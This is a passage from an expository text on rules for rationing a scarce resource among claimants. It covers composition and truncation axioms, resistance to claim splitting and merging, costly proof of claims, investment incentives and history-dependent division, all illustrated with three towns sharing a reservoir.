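When supply changes, two of the proposals for recognising need can give different results depending on whether the revision starts from the original claims or the announced awards. *A Characterization of a Family of Rules* (Thomson, 2006) gives short examples in which weighted proportional rules fail both composition axioms. These rules have the same formula as the absolute priority rule of Wintein and Heilmann. Suppose Town A's claim has twice the weight of the others. With 400 units, the towns get 100, 120 and 180. If the supply then drops to 200, dividing it by the original claims gives about 57, 57 and 86, while treating the announced awards as claims gives 80, 48 and 72. The results differ because A's first award was capped at its full claim, so it didn't reflect all of A's extra weight, and the revision then applies that weight again.

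The floor rule proposed by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues satisfies composition down, but it satisfies composition up only if the steward grants the floor once. They report that it satisfies both axioms because the floor does not depend on the supply. With a floor of 50, a supply of 400 gives the towns about 78, 133 and 189 units. If the steward divides 200 units first and then applies the same rule to the other 200 and the outstanding claims, the totals are about 100, 135 and 165, because every town gets a new floor in the second round. The steward can prevent this by recording that it has already granted the floor, but it is then using information that the list of outstanding claims does not contain.

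European insolvency law uses such a record when a debtor's assets are divided in several proceedings. *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Rule in Financial Networks* (Csóka and Herings, 2021) quotes a European regulation that lets creditors keep what they received in one proceeding, but lets them share in another only once other creditors of the same standing have received the same proportion of their claims. A steward could likewise give the next delivery of water to the town that had received the smallest proportion of its claim. This would correct an uneven first instalment, which composition up alone would not do.

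### Scale, excess claims and minimal rights

*Scale invariance*, also called homogeneity, requires that multiplying all the claims and the supply by the same number multiplies every award by that number. Claims of 10, 20 and 30 on a supply of 20 should lead to awards one tenth as large as in the towns' case. The abstract of *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods* (Moulin 2000) describes this as independence of the unit of measurement. Thomson calls that reading a mistake, and *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* explains why. If the authority sets a floor of 50 cubic metres and then switches to litres, the floor becomes 50,000 litres and the actual amount stays the same. But three villages with claims of 10, 20 and 30 cubic metres really do claim less water than the towns. Their supply of 20 cubic metres is too little to provide the floor of 50, so they would get 6⅔ each, although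 the towns' awards differ. Scale invariance forbids this, and therefore forbids any fixed threshold. Most tax schedules also violate it.

Two of the conditions that single out the contested garment rule are also standalone axioms. *Claims truncation invariance* requires that the part of a claim above the supply not affect the division. *Minimal rights first* requires that giving claimants their minimal rights before dividing the rest not change what each receives in total.

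With 200 units, truncation reduces C's claim from 300 to 200. Equal awards still gives each town 66⅔. The proportional division changes from 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 to 40, 80 and 80. The equal-losses division changes from 0, 50 and 150 to 0, 100 and 100.

With 400 units, C has a minimal right of 100, because A and B together claim only 300. If the steward gives C this amount first, 300 units remain for outstanding claims of 100, 200 and 200. The totals under equal losses are still 33⅓, 133⅓ and 233⅓. Under proportional division they become 60, 120 and 220, so C gets 20 more than without the first step. Under equal awards they become 100, 100 and 200, so C gets 50 more.

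These two axioms are also dual. C's minimal right of 100 is the part of its claim that exceeds the 200-unit shortage. Giving C those 100 units first affects the division of losses in the same way that truncation affects the division of awards.

| Axiom | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud | Floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
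| Composition down | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Composition up | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Truncation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimal rights first | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Self-duality | yes | no | no | yes | no |

### How two or three axioms select a rule

Young proved in 1988 that the proportional rule is the only rule that satisfies both self-duality and composition up. The proof is short and begins by showing that any rule with both properties also satisfies composition down, because it is self-dual. Self-duality also means that each town gets half its claim when supply is half of the total claims, so the towns get 50, 100 and 150 of 300 units.

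If the supply is 150, composition down lets the steward treat 50, 100 and 150 as the claims. The supply is half of their total, so the towns get 25, 50 and 75. If the supply is 450, composition up lets the steward give the towns 50, 100 and 150 first, then divide the other 150 units among the remaining claims, which are also 50, 100 and 150. The totals are 75, 150 and 225. Repeated halving gives proportional awards at ever closer levels of supply. A supply of 200 lies between two such levels, 187½ and 206¼, so by resource monotonicity Town A must get between 31¼ and about 34.4 units. Further halving narrows this range around 33⅓, its proportional award.

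Because the proof doesn't use equal treatment of equals, anyone who accepts both axioms must also give up priority and weights. A steward who revises forecasts has a practical reason to want composition, so Young's theorem is more useful here than it was in the defence of Curtis.

Equal awards follows from a different set of axioms. Dagan (1994), in *New Characterizations of Old Bankruptcy Rules*, a paper published in 1996, relies mainly on truncation, which he calls "independence of irrelevant claims". Together with equal treatment of equals and composition up, it leaves only the equal-awards rule. To see why, let the steward release the 200 units in parts:

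1. It releases 100 units. Truncation cuts every claim to 100, so the claims are equal and each town gets 33⅓.
2. Town A is still owed 66⅔. The steward releases that amount, truncation makes the outstanding claims equal again, and each town gets 22²⁄₉.
3. The last 33⅓ units are less than any outstanding claim, so each town gets 11¹⁄₉.

Each town has received 66⅔ units, and composition up would require the steward to reach the same division in a single step. This also explains why the Talmud rule drifts towards equal awards when the supply arrives in small instalments. The rule already satisfies truncation and equal treatment, and the instalments impose composition up on it.

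By duality, the equal-losses rule is the only one that satisfies equal treatment of equals, minimal rights first and composition down. No rule can satisfy all four of equal treatment, composition up, truncation and minimal rights first, because the first three require the equal-awards rule, which violates minimal rights first.

An authority that wants to protect small towns may find another characterisation of equal awards more persuasive. One of its conditions is that Town A should receive its full claim of 100 if the supply would cover everyone once all larger claims were cut to 100. This holds whenever the supply is at least 300 units. The same test applies to the other towns. Thomson reports a theorem by Herrero and Villar that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and composition down.

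### Moulin's theorem

Each of these theorems uses at least one axiom that favours a particular rule. Moulin left such axioms out and asked which rules satisfy consistency, both composition axioms and scale invariance. He found a large family of rules, but only three of them give equal awards to equal claims: proportional, equal awards and equal losses.

The other members of the family treat claimants unequally. They sort claimants into priority classes, as insolvency law does, and divide within any class of three or more either proportionally or by a weighted form of equal awards or equal losses. *Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods* (Moulin 1998), an earlier version of the paper, called these methods "inequitable". The published version calls them "asymmetric", which is a better description because, as Thomson points out, income, health or family responsibilities can be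 good reasons to treat equal claims differently.

A steward who wants both weights and composition can therefore use weighted equal awards, but not weighted proportional division. If A has a weight of 2 and B and C each have a weight of 1, A receives twice as much as each of them until its claim is met. The awards are 100, 50 and 50 with 200 units, and 100, 150 and 150 with 400. They are the same whether the steward starts afresh or revises an earlier division.

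The theorem requires at least three potential claimants, because consistency doesn't restrict rules for only two. Suppose two towns have claims, and the larger is between one and three times the smaller. One rule has them share equally at first, then gives the larger claimant three units for every one that goes to the other, switching at the point that would let both claims be fully met at the same time. For any two claims in this range, the rule satisfies scale invariance and both composition axioms. If towns A, B and C have claims of 100, 200 and 300 units and the rule is applied to each pair separately, A and B share equally until each has 50, B and C share equally until each has 150, and A and C divide every unit in the ratio 1:3.

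These arrangements conflict when all three towns are involved. If A gets 50 units, B must get 50 under its agreement with A, and C must get 150 under its agreement with A. But B and C would then have 200 units between them, which their own agreement splits into 100 each. Thomson's proof of Moulin's theorem eliminates other rules for pairs by showing that they lead to conflicts of this kind.

The result also changes when the resource comes in whole units. Moulin proved that only priority rules then satisfy consistency and the composition axioms. If the authority delivered water only in full tankers and ruled out lotteries, the steward would have to give up one of these axioms or always serve the same town first.

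### Dropping an axiom

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* proves that consistency and the composition axioms together imply continuity. If one claim or the supply changes by one unit, no award changes by more than one unit. An authority that accepts these axioms therefore avoids the jumps from small measurement errors that made the half-and-half rule indefensible. The axioms also imply that a larger claim never reduces its owner's award or increases anyone else's. They imply population monotonicity too, which means that no existing claimant gains when a new one joins. If a hamlet joins and takes 10 units, consistency requires the three towns to divide the rest by the same rule, and resource monotonicity ensures that none of them gains from the smaller supply.

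The case for resource monotonicity is the strongest, because a rule that violates it can reward a town for wasting water. A monotonic rule also lets the steward recalculate after rain without taking back water from anyone. If the rule satisfies composition as well, nobody gains by arguing over whether to recalculate. The authority could also settle that argument in advance by ordering the steward always to recalculate from the original claims. The Talmud rule and the weighted proportional rule are then workable, as long as the steward keeps a record of those claims and nobody can treat one year's water as a series of separate problems.

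Dropping only one composition axiom admits rules that handle revisions in only one direction. For example, Young's equal-sacrifice method with u(x) = −1/x satisfies composition down but not composition up. It gives the towns about 82, 138 and 180 units when 400 arrive at once, but about 89, 141 and 171 when they arrive in two instalments of 200. Its dual satisfies composition up but not composition down. A steward that deliberately starts with low forecasts needs composition up more, because its revisions will usually add water.

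Scale invariance is the easiest to question, since people need a certain amount of water to live, not a certain fraction of a claim. Christopher Chambers conjectured in 2006 that, even without scale invariance, symmetry, consistency and both composition axioms would leave the same three rules as in Moulin's result. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* refutes this, with a proof based on ideas from AI models. These four axioms leave exactly the family of rules with the adjustable number θ described earlier. With θ = −0.01, for example, the towns get about 80.6, 141.3 and 178.1 of 400 units, whether the water is divided in one step or two.

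The authority could use this family to favour small towns moderately without causing problems when it revises the division. It would still have to choose θ, which is stated per unit of water, so its value changes if the authority switches from cubic metres to litres. The family guarantees a minimum only at the equal-awards end. If the authority wants a fixed floor of 50 units for drinking water, with proportional division above it, it must decide before the season whether to redo the whole division after later rain or only add to what the towns have already received.

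## Claims that are inflated, split or merged

So far the steward has worked from a correct list of claims. In practice, a claimant may ask for more than it is due, register under several names, or join with others and register under one. Splitting and merging are harder to object to than inflating, because the claims still total 600 units and every unit is genuine.

### More names or fewer

With 200 units in the reservoir, the equal awards rule gives each town 66⅔. If Town C registers its three districts as separate claimants, each with a claim of 100, there are five claimants who get 40 units each, and C's total rises to 120. If C instead registered thirty neighbourhoods with claims of 10 each, it would collect 187½ units, leaving 6¼ each for A and B.

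The equal-losses rule rewards merging instead. It normally gives A nothing and B 50 units. If A and B register as a single claimant with a claim of 300, their claim equals C's, so the steward gives each side 100. This doubles the two small towns' joint award at C's expense.

| Names on the list | Equal awards | Equal losses | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 0, 50, 150 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 |
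| C as three claimants of 100 | 40, 40, 120 | 20, 120, 60 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 |
| A and B as one claimant of 300 | 100 together, 100 | 100 together, 100 | 100 together, 100 |

Under equal awards, each name receives an equal share of the water, so a claimant gains by splitting a claim among several names. Equal losses divides the shortage equally among the names, so claimants gain by merging their claims under fewer names. The number of names makes no difference under the proportional rule. Here it awards a third of every claim, so a claim of 300 receives 100 whether it is filed whole or as three claims of 100.

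A guaranteed minimum for each claimant has the same weakness as equal awards. With a floor of 50 units, C receives 77.8 of the 200 units. If C registers as three claimants, the five floors require 250 units, so the floor drops to 40 and C gets 120. An authority that sets a floor must therefore decide who counts as a claimant and stop anyone from changing the number of claimants. This is easy with towns, which have boundaries, and harder with creditors, who can set up subsidiaries.

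### Why only proportional division is immune

O'Neill introduced the requirement that merging or splitting claims should never change the total that the parties involved receive. According to Zumer and colleagues' summary of his result, the proportional rule is the only one that meets this requirement while also handing out the whole supply, treating claimants symmetrically, being continuous, and ignoring claimants whose claim is zero.

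The three towns show why. Suppose a rule is immune to both merging and splitting and treats equal claims equally. If A and B merge, their joint award can't change, so C's can't either. There are now two claims of 300, which must receive 100 each, so C must have received 100 before the merger too. If A and C instead merge into a claim of 400 and then split it into two claims of 200, B's award doesn't change. B is now one of three equal claimants, so it gets 66⅔, which leaves 33⅓ for A. The same steps work whenever the claims are multiples of a common unit, and continuity extends the result to other claims.

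*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, a later working paper by Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), weakens the assumptions by considering only merging and splitting by identical claimants, such as the three districts of C with claims of 100 each. When claims are positive rational numbers, the proportional rule is the only one immune to these moves. Adding either continuity or claims monotonicity extends the result to all claims.

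Some rules prevent claimants from gaining by splitting their claims but not by merging them, or the reverse. De Frutos characterised the parametric rules of each kind in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*. Biung-Ghi Ju obtained similar results in 2003 for moves involving only two claimants at a time. Ju, Eiichi Miyagawa and Toyotaka Sakai later studied groups whose members transfer parts of their claims to one another, and allowed a claim to have several dimensions.

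If all three towns kept splitting until each claimant was owed one unit, the steward would face 600 equal claims, and any rule that treats equals equally would give each a third of a unit. The towns would receive 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units in total. So an authority that adopts equal awards but lets anyone register under any number of names may end up with proportional division anyway.

### The Talmud family

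In 2006, Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar generalised the Talmud rule by letting it switch from equalising awards to equalising losses at any fraction θ of the total claims, from 0 to 1, instead of at one half. The resulting rules form the *TAL family*. If S is the sum of the claims, TAL-θ awards

xᵢ = min{θcᵢ, λ} when E ≤ θS,

xᵢ = max{θcᵢ, cᵢ − μ} when E > θS,

where λ or μ is set so that the awards add up to the supply. As the supply grows, the rule first equalises awards until every claimant has the fraction θ of its claim, and then equalises losses above that level. With 300 units in the reservoir, half of what the authority owes, the family gives these divisions:

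| θ | Awards to A, B, C | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 100, 200 | equal losses |
| ⅓ | 33⅓, 83⅓, 183⅓ | |
| ½ | 50, 100, 150 | Talmud rule |
| ⅔ | 66⅔, 116⅔, 116⅔ | |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100 | equal awards |

Moreno-Ternero showed in 2007 that, under these rules, merging claims never increases the joint award when the supply, as a fraction of total claims, is below θ, and splitting a claim never increases its total award when the fraction is above θ. The fraction here is one half. Under TAL-⅓, Towns A and B could raise their joint award from 116⅔ to 150 by merging. Under TAL-⅔, Town C could raise its total from 116⅔ to 180 by splitting into three. At θ = ½, neither move helps, because each town gets half its claim, which is also its proportional award. This no longer holds when the supply changes. For example, with 200 units, the Talmud rule gives C 75, and C could raise this to 120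 by splitting into three.

### When anyone can claim anything

Overstating a claim is a simpler manoeuvre, and every rule in this literature is open to it, because a larger claim never reduces an award and usually increases it. If the authority had lost its records and the steward had to accept any claim up to the 200 units in the reservoir, each town would claim all 200 under either the proportional rule or equal losses, and each would get 66⅔. Equal awards would have given them the same amounts before any town inflated its claim.

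Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) proved in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* that this holds for a large class of rules. The rule only has to hand out the whole supply, treat equal claims equally, and never give a larger claim a smaller award. The result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no claimant could gain by changing only its own claim. If a town receives less than 66⅔ units, it can raise its claim to the maximum. No other town then claims more, so none receives more, and the town gets at least an equal share, which is 66⅔ units. So in equilibrium every town must already have at least 66⅔ units, and the reservoir holds only enough for each to have exactly that.

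When Ashlagi and colleagues replaced the third condition with claims monotonicity, equal division still followed with up to three claimants, but not with more. To restore equal division for larger groups, they had to add "nonbossiness", which means that a claimant cannot change other claimants' awards without changing its own.

The result means that most of the debate between the rules matters only if records are good. Without any check on claims, Town C gets the same 66⅔ units whether the authority has chosen equal awards, equal losses or proportions, and whether it promised C 300 units or 100. If claimants can split their claims among extra names but can't inflate the total, the division moves towards proportions, whereas inflation without splitting moves it towards equality.

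### When claims cost something to prove

Courts fall between the extremes of perfect records and no records. They demand evidence and punish fraud, which discourages lying but also burdens honest claimants. Zumer and colleagues study this case, which Ashlagi and colleagues left open.

In their model, a claimant pays p for each unit of its claim that is true and q for each unit that is false, with q at least as large as p. They justify constant rates by noting that lawyers often charge a percentage of the disputed amount and penalties tend to rise with the size of a fraud. Both rates are in the same currency as the awards, so a town's net result is its award minus its costs. No one may claim more than the supply, and the true claims must add up to more than the supply. A reservoir with 300 units meets these conditions for the three towns, but one with 200 doesn't, because the authority owes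 C more than 200.

Everything depends on a claimant's *marginal gain*, the extra water it receives for one more unit of claim. If proving a true unit costs more than the unit brings in, an honest town will leave it off its claim. If inventing a unit costs less than it brings in, a selfish town will invent it. A rule therefore makes truthful reporting a best response in every claims problem exactly when

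p ≤ the smallest marginal gain that ever occurs, and q ≥ the largest.

Under the proportional rule, the marginal gain from a larger claim is E(S − cᵢ)/S². With 300 units of water, the gain is about 0.42 for Town A, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for C. If honest proof costs the equivalent of 0.3 units of water per unit claimed, Town C does best by proving only about 248 of its 300 units. Its award falls by about 14 units, but it saves nearly 16 units' worth of proof costs.

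A rate of 0.2 would stop this, but the authority has to set its rates without knowing which claims problem will arise. Suppose one town claims all 300 units in the reservoir and the others claim 3 between them. Claiming an extra unit then brings that town only 0.01 units of water. If it claims 6 units and the others claim 297, an extra unit brings it 0.97. In more extreme cases, the gain can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The proportional rule therefore guarantees honesty only if true claims cost nothing to prove and each false unit costs at least as much as a unit of water is worth.

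This is a worst-case result, and an authority that knows roughly what claims and supply to expect can do better. If the true claims are 100, 200 and 300 and the supply stays between 300 and 590 units, a town facing honest neighbours has no reason to misreport under the proportional rule as long as p is at most 0.25 and q is at least about 0.82. The false-claim rate has to be that high because some shortages are mild. With 590 units in the reservoir, the steward meets nearly every claim in full, so a small town gains almost a whole unit of water for each unit it invents.

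Equal awards and equal losses fail for simpler reasons. With 300 units, equal awards gives each town 100, so B and C gain nothing from proving more than 100 units and would stop there if proof cost anything. A claimant whose claim is small enough to be met in full gains a full unit of water for each false unit. Under equal losses, Town A receives nothing and has no reason to pay for proof. With N claimants, equal losses needs a somewhat lower penalty, 1 − 1/N, because anyone who inflates a claim also bears part of the larger shortage.

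### The rule with the widest range

To keep claims truthful, a rule must include penalties and keep the burden of honest proof low. If all three towns claim the whole 300 units, at least one gets 100 or fewer, an average of at most a third of a unit per unit claimed. Its marginal gain must therefore be a third or less at some point. If each claims 150 instead, at least one gets 100 or more, an average of at least two thirds, so its marginal gain must be two thirds or more at some point. For N claimants, the same argument shows that truthfulness requires a burden of proof p ≤ 1/N and a penalty q ≥ 1 − 1/N. This holds for any rule under which awards change continuously with claims and have only finitely many kinks.

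TAL-1/N reaches both limits, so it keeps claimants truthful at every pair of rates at which any such rule does. It avoids the two situations that defeat the other rules:

- Equal awards ignores extra units once a claimant reaches the common ceiling. As long as no claim exceeds the supply, total claims are at most N times the supply, so TAL-1/N never has to use its equal-awards formula to hold anyone down.
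- Equal losses ignores small claims altogether. TAL-1/N always pays at least 1/N of a claim, so even the smallest claimant gets something for each unit it proves.

TAL-⅓ awards Towns A, B and C 33⅓, 83⅓ and 183⅓ of the 300 units. The last unit of its claim brings Town A a third of a unit of water, and Towns B and C half a unit each. If honest proof costs the equivalent of 0.3 units of water per unit of claim, all three towns still gain by proving their full claims, whereas C would hold back about 52 units under the proportional rule. The most that one more unit of claim can bring is two thirds of a unit, which happens when the towns have similar claims, for example 150 each. The extra unit then adds a unit to the shortage, and the claimant bears only a third of it.

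With two claimants, the limits for both rates are one half, and TAL-½ is the contested garment rule. Each extra unit of claim brings exactly half a unit, because the gain comes out of the contested part, which the claimants split equally. Zumer and colleagues prove that no other rule does as well for two claimants. They leave open whether a rule outside the TAL family can match TAL-1/N for three or more.

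Even the best rule, TAL-1/N, works only under stricter conditions as the number of claimants grows. If honest proof costs a fixed fraction of what false proof costs, that fraction must be at most 1/(N − 1), which is one half for three towns and one hundredth for 101 claimants. The rule also moves towards equal losses as N grows, because the share of each claim it guarantees, 1/N, shrinks.

Proving honest claims also uses up resources. If q is ⅔ and p is 0.2, the towns spend the equivalent of 120 units proving their 600 units of true claims, which leaves a net benefit of 180 from a supply of 300. Town A receives 33⅓ units and spends the equivalent of 20. Zumer and colleagues show that TAL-1/N keeps this waste as low as truthfulness allows. They explain that TAL-1/N needs the lowest penalty, and that stricter penalties tend to require stricter evidence, so honest claimants also have to spend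 more on proof. The proportional rule would need a q of at least 1. If p is always 30 per cent of q, p would then be at least 0.3, and Town C already underclaims at 0.3.

None of this gives an authority with good records a reason to abandon proportional division. If it can look up each town's entitlement in its own ledger, p is zero, and once q reaches 1 the proportional rule makes the truth strictly better for every town than any other report. Equal awards can never guarantee this, and neither can equal losses when there are three or more claimants. Proportional division also protects against merging, while TAL-⅓ would let A and B gain 33⅓ units by registering together. The case for TAL-1/N is strongest when claimants have to document their own claims at some expense and the authority can verify who they are. The proof doesn't cover debts larger than the supply, fixed filing fees, or penalties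 that rise faster than the size of the lie, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Effects on investment

The size of a genuine claim can also depend on the division rule. Creditors decide how much to lend before they know whether the firm will fail, and the division they expect in bankruptcy affects that decision. Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs (2013), in *On the investment implications of bankruptcy laws*, asked whether this effect could explain why bankruptcy procedures mostly use proportional division.

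In one model, investors put money into a firm that either succeeds and pays a return or fails and keeps only a fraction β of its value. If the firm fails, each additional dollar invested by one of n investors costs her 1 − β under proportional division, (1 − β)/n under equal losses and 1 − β/n under equal awards. With two investors and a β of 0.4, she loses 60, 30 and 80 cents respectively. Equal losses makes the other investors bear part of the loss on her additional dollar, while equal awards gives them part of what survives of it.

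Under equal losses, each investor wants to invest less when the others invest more, which works against the direct effect. Even so, total investment is always highest under equal losses and lowest under equal awards.

Büyükboyacı, Gürdal and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Investment Implications of Bankruptcy Laws*, tested the prediction on 352 undergraduates in Ankara over 30 sessions. They measured each student's attitude to risk with a series of lotteries, then had the students play 36 rounds in changing pairs. Each round, both students had 400 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project, which either doubled in value or fell to 40 per cent of its value. The chance of success was 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6, depending on the session. The rule for dividing a failed project changed every nine rounds, alternating between proportional division and one of the other two.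 To keep the instructions simple, the experimenters used versions of equal awards and equal losses without the usual caps.

| Sessions | Rule | Average investment per student |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses and proportional | Equal losses | 264.7 |
| | Proportional | 245.0 |
| Equal awards and proportional | Equal awards | 194.7 |
| | Proportional | 227.2 |

Büyükboyacı and colleagues estimate that switching from proportional division to equal losses raised a pair's total investment by 42.7 tokens, and that switching to equal awards lowered it by 69.2, after controlling for the chance of success, risk attitudes, experience and gender. Each effect had the same direction at every chance of success. In more cautious tests, which treat each group of four students as one observation, equal losses had a significant effect at the 5 per cent level only when the chance of success was 0.45, and equal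 awards only when it was 0.6.

The students also invested far more than the theory predicts in the worst gamble, which had a 0.3 chance of success. Under proportional division they should have invested nothing, but they invested an average of 194 tokens in one set of sessions and 165 in the other. The model therefore seems better at ranking the rules than at predicting how much people invest.

If the three towns had earned their claims by paying for the reservoir, the authority would face a similar choice. Equal losses would encourage larger contributions, but these are not always desirable. In the experiment, projects with a 0.3 chance of success lost 12 per cent of their value on average, yet each student put in about 27 more tokens under equal losses than under proportional division. In their theoretical model, Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs find that proportional division always leaves the worst-off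 investor better off than either alternative, though it attracts less money than equal losses.

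## When the shortage never ends

The three towns' claims renew every year, whereas a bankruptcy ends once the court has divided the estate. The steward also has a record of what each town received before. Small disadvantages add up over time. If the meter at Town A always reads 2 units too high, the town is 2 units short each year and 40 short after twenty years, which is more than a whole year's award under the proportional rule.

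Suppose the reservoir now holds 200 units every year.

### Carrying unpaid amounts forward

Under the equal-losses rule, Town A gets nothing in the first year. Since the figures never change, it gets nothing in any later year either. One obvious remedy is to add the unpaid amounts to the next year's claims, but it does not help:

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in year 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
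| Award in year 1 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Unpaid after year 1 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Claim in year 2, including unpaid amounts | 200 | 350 | 450 |
| Award in year 2 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Unpaid after year 2 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

In the second year the claims total 1,000 and the shortfall is 800. Splitting the shortfall equally would take 266⅔ units from each town, which is more than A's whole claim of 200, so A loses all of it and the other two lose 300 each. In year t, A's enlarged claim is 100t units and the common loss is 150t, so A never receives anything.

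Carrying losses forward fails as a remedy because Town A has lost the fewest units. It falls 100 units further behind each year, while B and C each fall 150 behind. The remedy can even hurt A. If the reservoir holds 400 units in the second year, the ordinary equal-losses rule gives A 33⅓. If last year's losses are added to the claims, each town gets 200 units less than its enlarged claim, which leaves A with nothing, B with 150 and C with 250.

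The proportional and equal-awards rules also give the same awards every year, whether or not unpaid amounts are added to later claims, as long as each year's new claims and supply stay the same. Under the Talmud rule, adding the unpaid amounts changes the awards. The towns get 50, 75 and 75 units in the first year. In the second year, half of A's enlarged claim is 75 units, which no longer keeps A below an equal share, so each town gets 66⅔ from then on.

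### Rules that use the record

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues turned this remedy into a general method in December 2025. They represent history as a list of past claims and awards. It makes no difference which rule produced those awards, or whether any rule did. Their method extends any ordinary rule R in three steps:

1. Add each claimant's past losses to its present claim. The result, c̃ᵢ, is the "history-adjusted claim".
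2. Apply R to the adjusted claims and the present supply.
3. If this gives anyone more than their present claim, cut the award to that claim and share the excess equally among the others, repeating where necessary.

As a formula, the award is

xᵢ = min{cᵢ, Rᵢ(c̃, E) + λ},

where λ makes the awards add up to the supply.

Suppose that last year a careless official served the towns in alphabetical order, so that A and B got 100 units each and C got none. The unpaid amounts are 0, 100 and 300, and the adjusted claims are 100, 300 and 600. The result this year depends heavily on R:

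| Rule R | Awards this year | Two-year totals |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20, 60, 120 | 120, 160, 120 |
| Equal awards | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 166⅔, 166⅔, 66⅔ |
| Equal losses | 0, 0, 200 | 100, 100, 200 |

The equal awards version does not help Town C, because its ordinary claim is already larger than the common award. The proportional version corrects the error slowly. Last year Town A received 66⅔ units more than its proportional award. It is still 53⅓ units ahead after this year and almost 32 ahead after the seventh year.

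The third step matters when old losses are large compared with present claims. Suppose the steward has used equal losses for ten years, and the towns are short by 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 units. The authority then switches to the proportional version, and the reservoir holds 500 units. The adjusted claims of 1,100, 1,700 and 1,800 would give Town A 119.6 units. The third step cuts this to 100 and splits the other 19.6 equally between B and C, which end up with 194.6 and 205.4.

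Town A now gets its full claim for the year, but it gets back none of the 1,000 units it missed. Under this method, the steward never repays past losses, because nobody receives more than their present claim. Each year's loss is therefore zero or more, and the running total cannot fall. Past losses can still influence how the steward divides a later year's supply.

### What the method keeps and what it loses

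If R is anonymous, continuous, scale invariant or resource monotonic, the extended rule is too. It also keeps equal treatment of equals, but two claimants now count as equal only if they have the same current claim, the same total of past claims and the same total of past awards.

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues include both halves of order preservation in this list, but the half about losses does not belong there. Suppose two towns claimed 100 units each last year and claim 100 again now. The first got nothing last year and the second got everything. With 90 units to divide, the proportional version gives them 60 and 30. The first town loses 40 and the second loses 70, but the paper's definition requires the town with the worse history to lose at least as much as the other. The definition seems wrong here, since the purpose of counting history is to give the first town more.

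The method can fail to preserve consistency, both composition axioms, self-duality, claims monotonicity and population monotonicity. In one example from the paper, two claimants ask for 2 and 15 from a supply of 15, with past losses of 1 and 20. The proportional version awards them about 1.2 and 13.8. When a third claimant arrives with a present claim of 1 and past losses of 100, the awards become 2, 12 and 1, so the first claimant gets more after a new rival arrives.

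The equal sharing in the third step causes this. Because of its old losses, the newcomer is first assigned far more than it is allowed to receive, and splitting the excess equally favours whoever has a small claim. The authority could instead share the excess in proportion to the adjusted claims, which gives awards of min{cᵢ, λc̃ᵢ}. That version is consistent, and no existing claimant gains when a new one joins. It is also the absolute priority rule of Wintein and Heilmann, with the strength of each claim set at c̃ᵢ/cᵢ, so past losses make a claim stronger.

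Two axioms rule out this alternative. *Balanced treatment* requires the third step to change two claimants' awards by the same amount if both end up below their present claims. *Non-arbitrariness* requires that a claimant whom the third step raises to its full claim gain no more from that step than a claimant who still falls short. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that only their method of extending rules satisfies both axioms.

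The theorem gives no reason to count past losses in full, rather than at half weight or not at all. Both axioms compare the final awards with what R gives for the adjusted claims, so they assume the first step. If past losses counted at half weight, the proportional awards after the official's mistake would be 25, 62½ and 112½.

### Should past losses strengthen present claims?

Whether a shortfall carries over to the next year depends on what the town has a claim to. If the authority owes Town C a quantity of water, it still owes any shortfall after the year ends, just as Romeo still owes Abram in autumn whatever he failed to pay in spring. If it owes Town A enough to drink each year, carrying the shortfall forward makes little sense, because water delivered now can't meet last year's need. The authority failed the town and may owe it compensation, but probably not in the form of extra water.

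Some losses do lasting damage. If a drought killed B's orchards, the farmers may need more water for several years to establish new trees, or they may have given up and need less. The record of past losses doesn't show which happened, so a steward that cares about lasting harm should look at present needs.

Counting losses in full also makes inaccurate records more harmful. If Town C falsely claims an extra unit this year and does not receive it, that unit becomes part of C's adjusted claim next year and every year after. An authority could limit the damage by letting old losses expire. An earlier model by Moreno-Ternero and Vidal-Puga (2021) allows some of this flexibility by replacing the full record with an index of what each claimant received, which can be an average or the award from one chosen period.

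### Claims based on past use

Carrying losses forward helps claimants who received less. Basing each claim on what the claimant used before does the opposite, favoring those who received more.

Suppose each town's claim is its use in the previous year, and the steward applies equal losses once. The towns use 0, 50 and 150 units, which become their claims for the next year. These total 200 units, so the reservoir can meet every claim in full. The shortage has ended on paper only because Town A no longer has a claim. Equal awards would erase Town C's larger entitlement just as fast, since all three towns would claim 66⅔ units from then on. The proportional rule would at least preserve the ratio between the claims.

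Use-based claims also penalise saving. Suppose Town B repairs its pipes and cuts its use from 200 units to 150 just before the authority measures everyone's use. In the next drought, proportional division of 200 units gives the towns 36.4, 54.5 and 109.1 units. Town B left 50 units a year in the reservoir, but it gets 12 units less than it would have with leaking pipes. Town C has a reason to run its sprinklers in wet years. Fishing quotas raise the same problem. A regulator that divides a shrinking catch according to past landings gives less to crews that held back than to the boats that did most to deplete the stock.

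Past use is still worth considering because it shows how much people depend on a resource. Farmers planted trees and crews bought boats on the assumption that the supply would continue. A meter reading is also harder to fake than a statement of need. The authority can remove the incentive to waste by choosing a measuring period that ended before anyone knew it would count. That does not help a town that had already fixed its pipes, and a town founded later would have no record. If the authority updates the period every few years, the incentive to waste returns. It could count verified savings as use, but it would then have to estimate what Town B would have used without the repairs.

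### A division that happens only once

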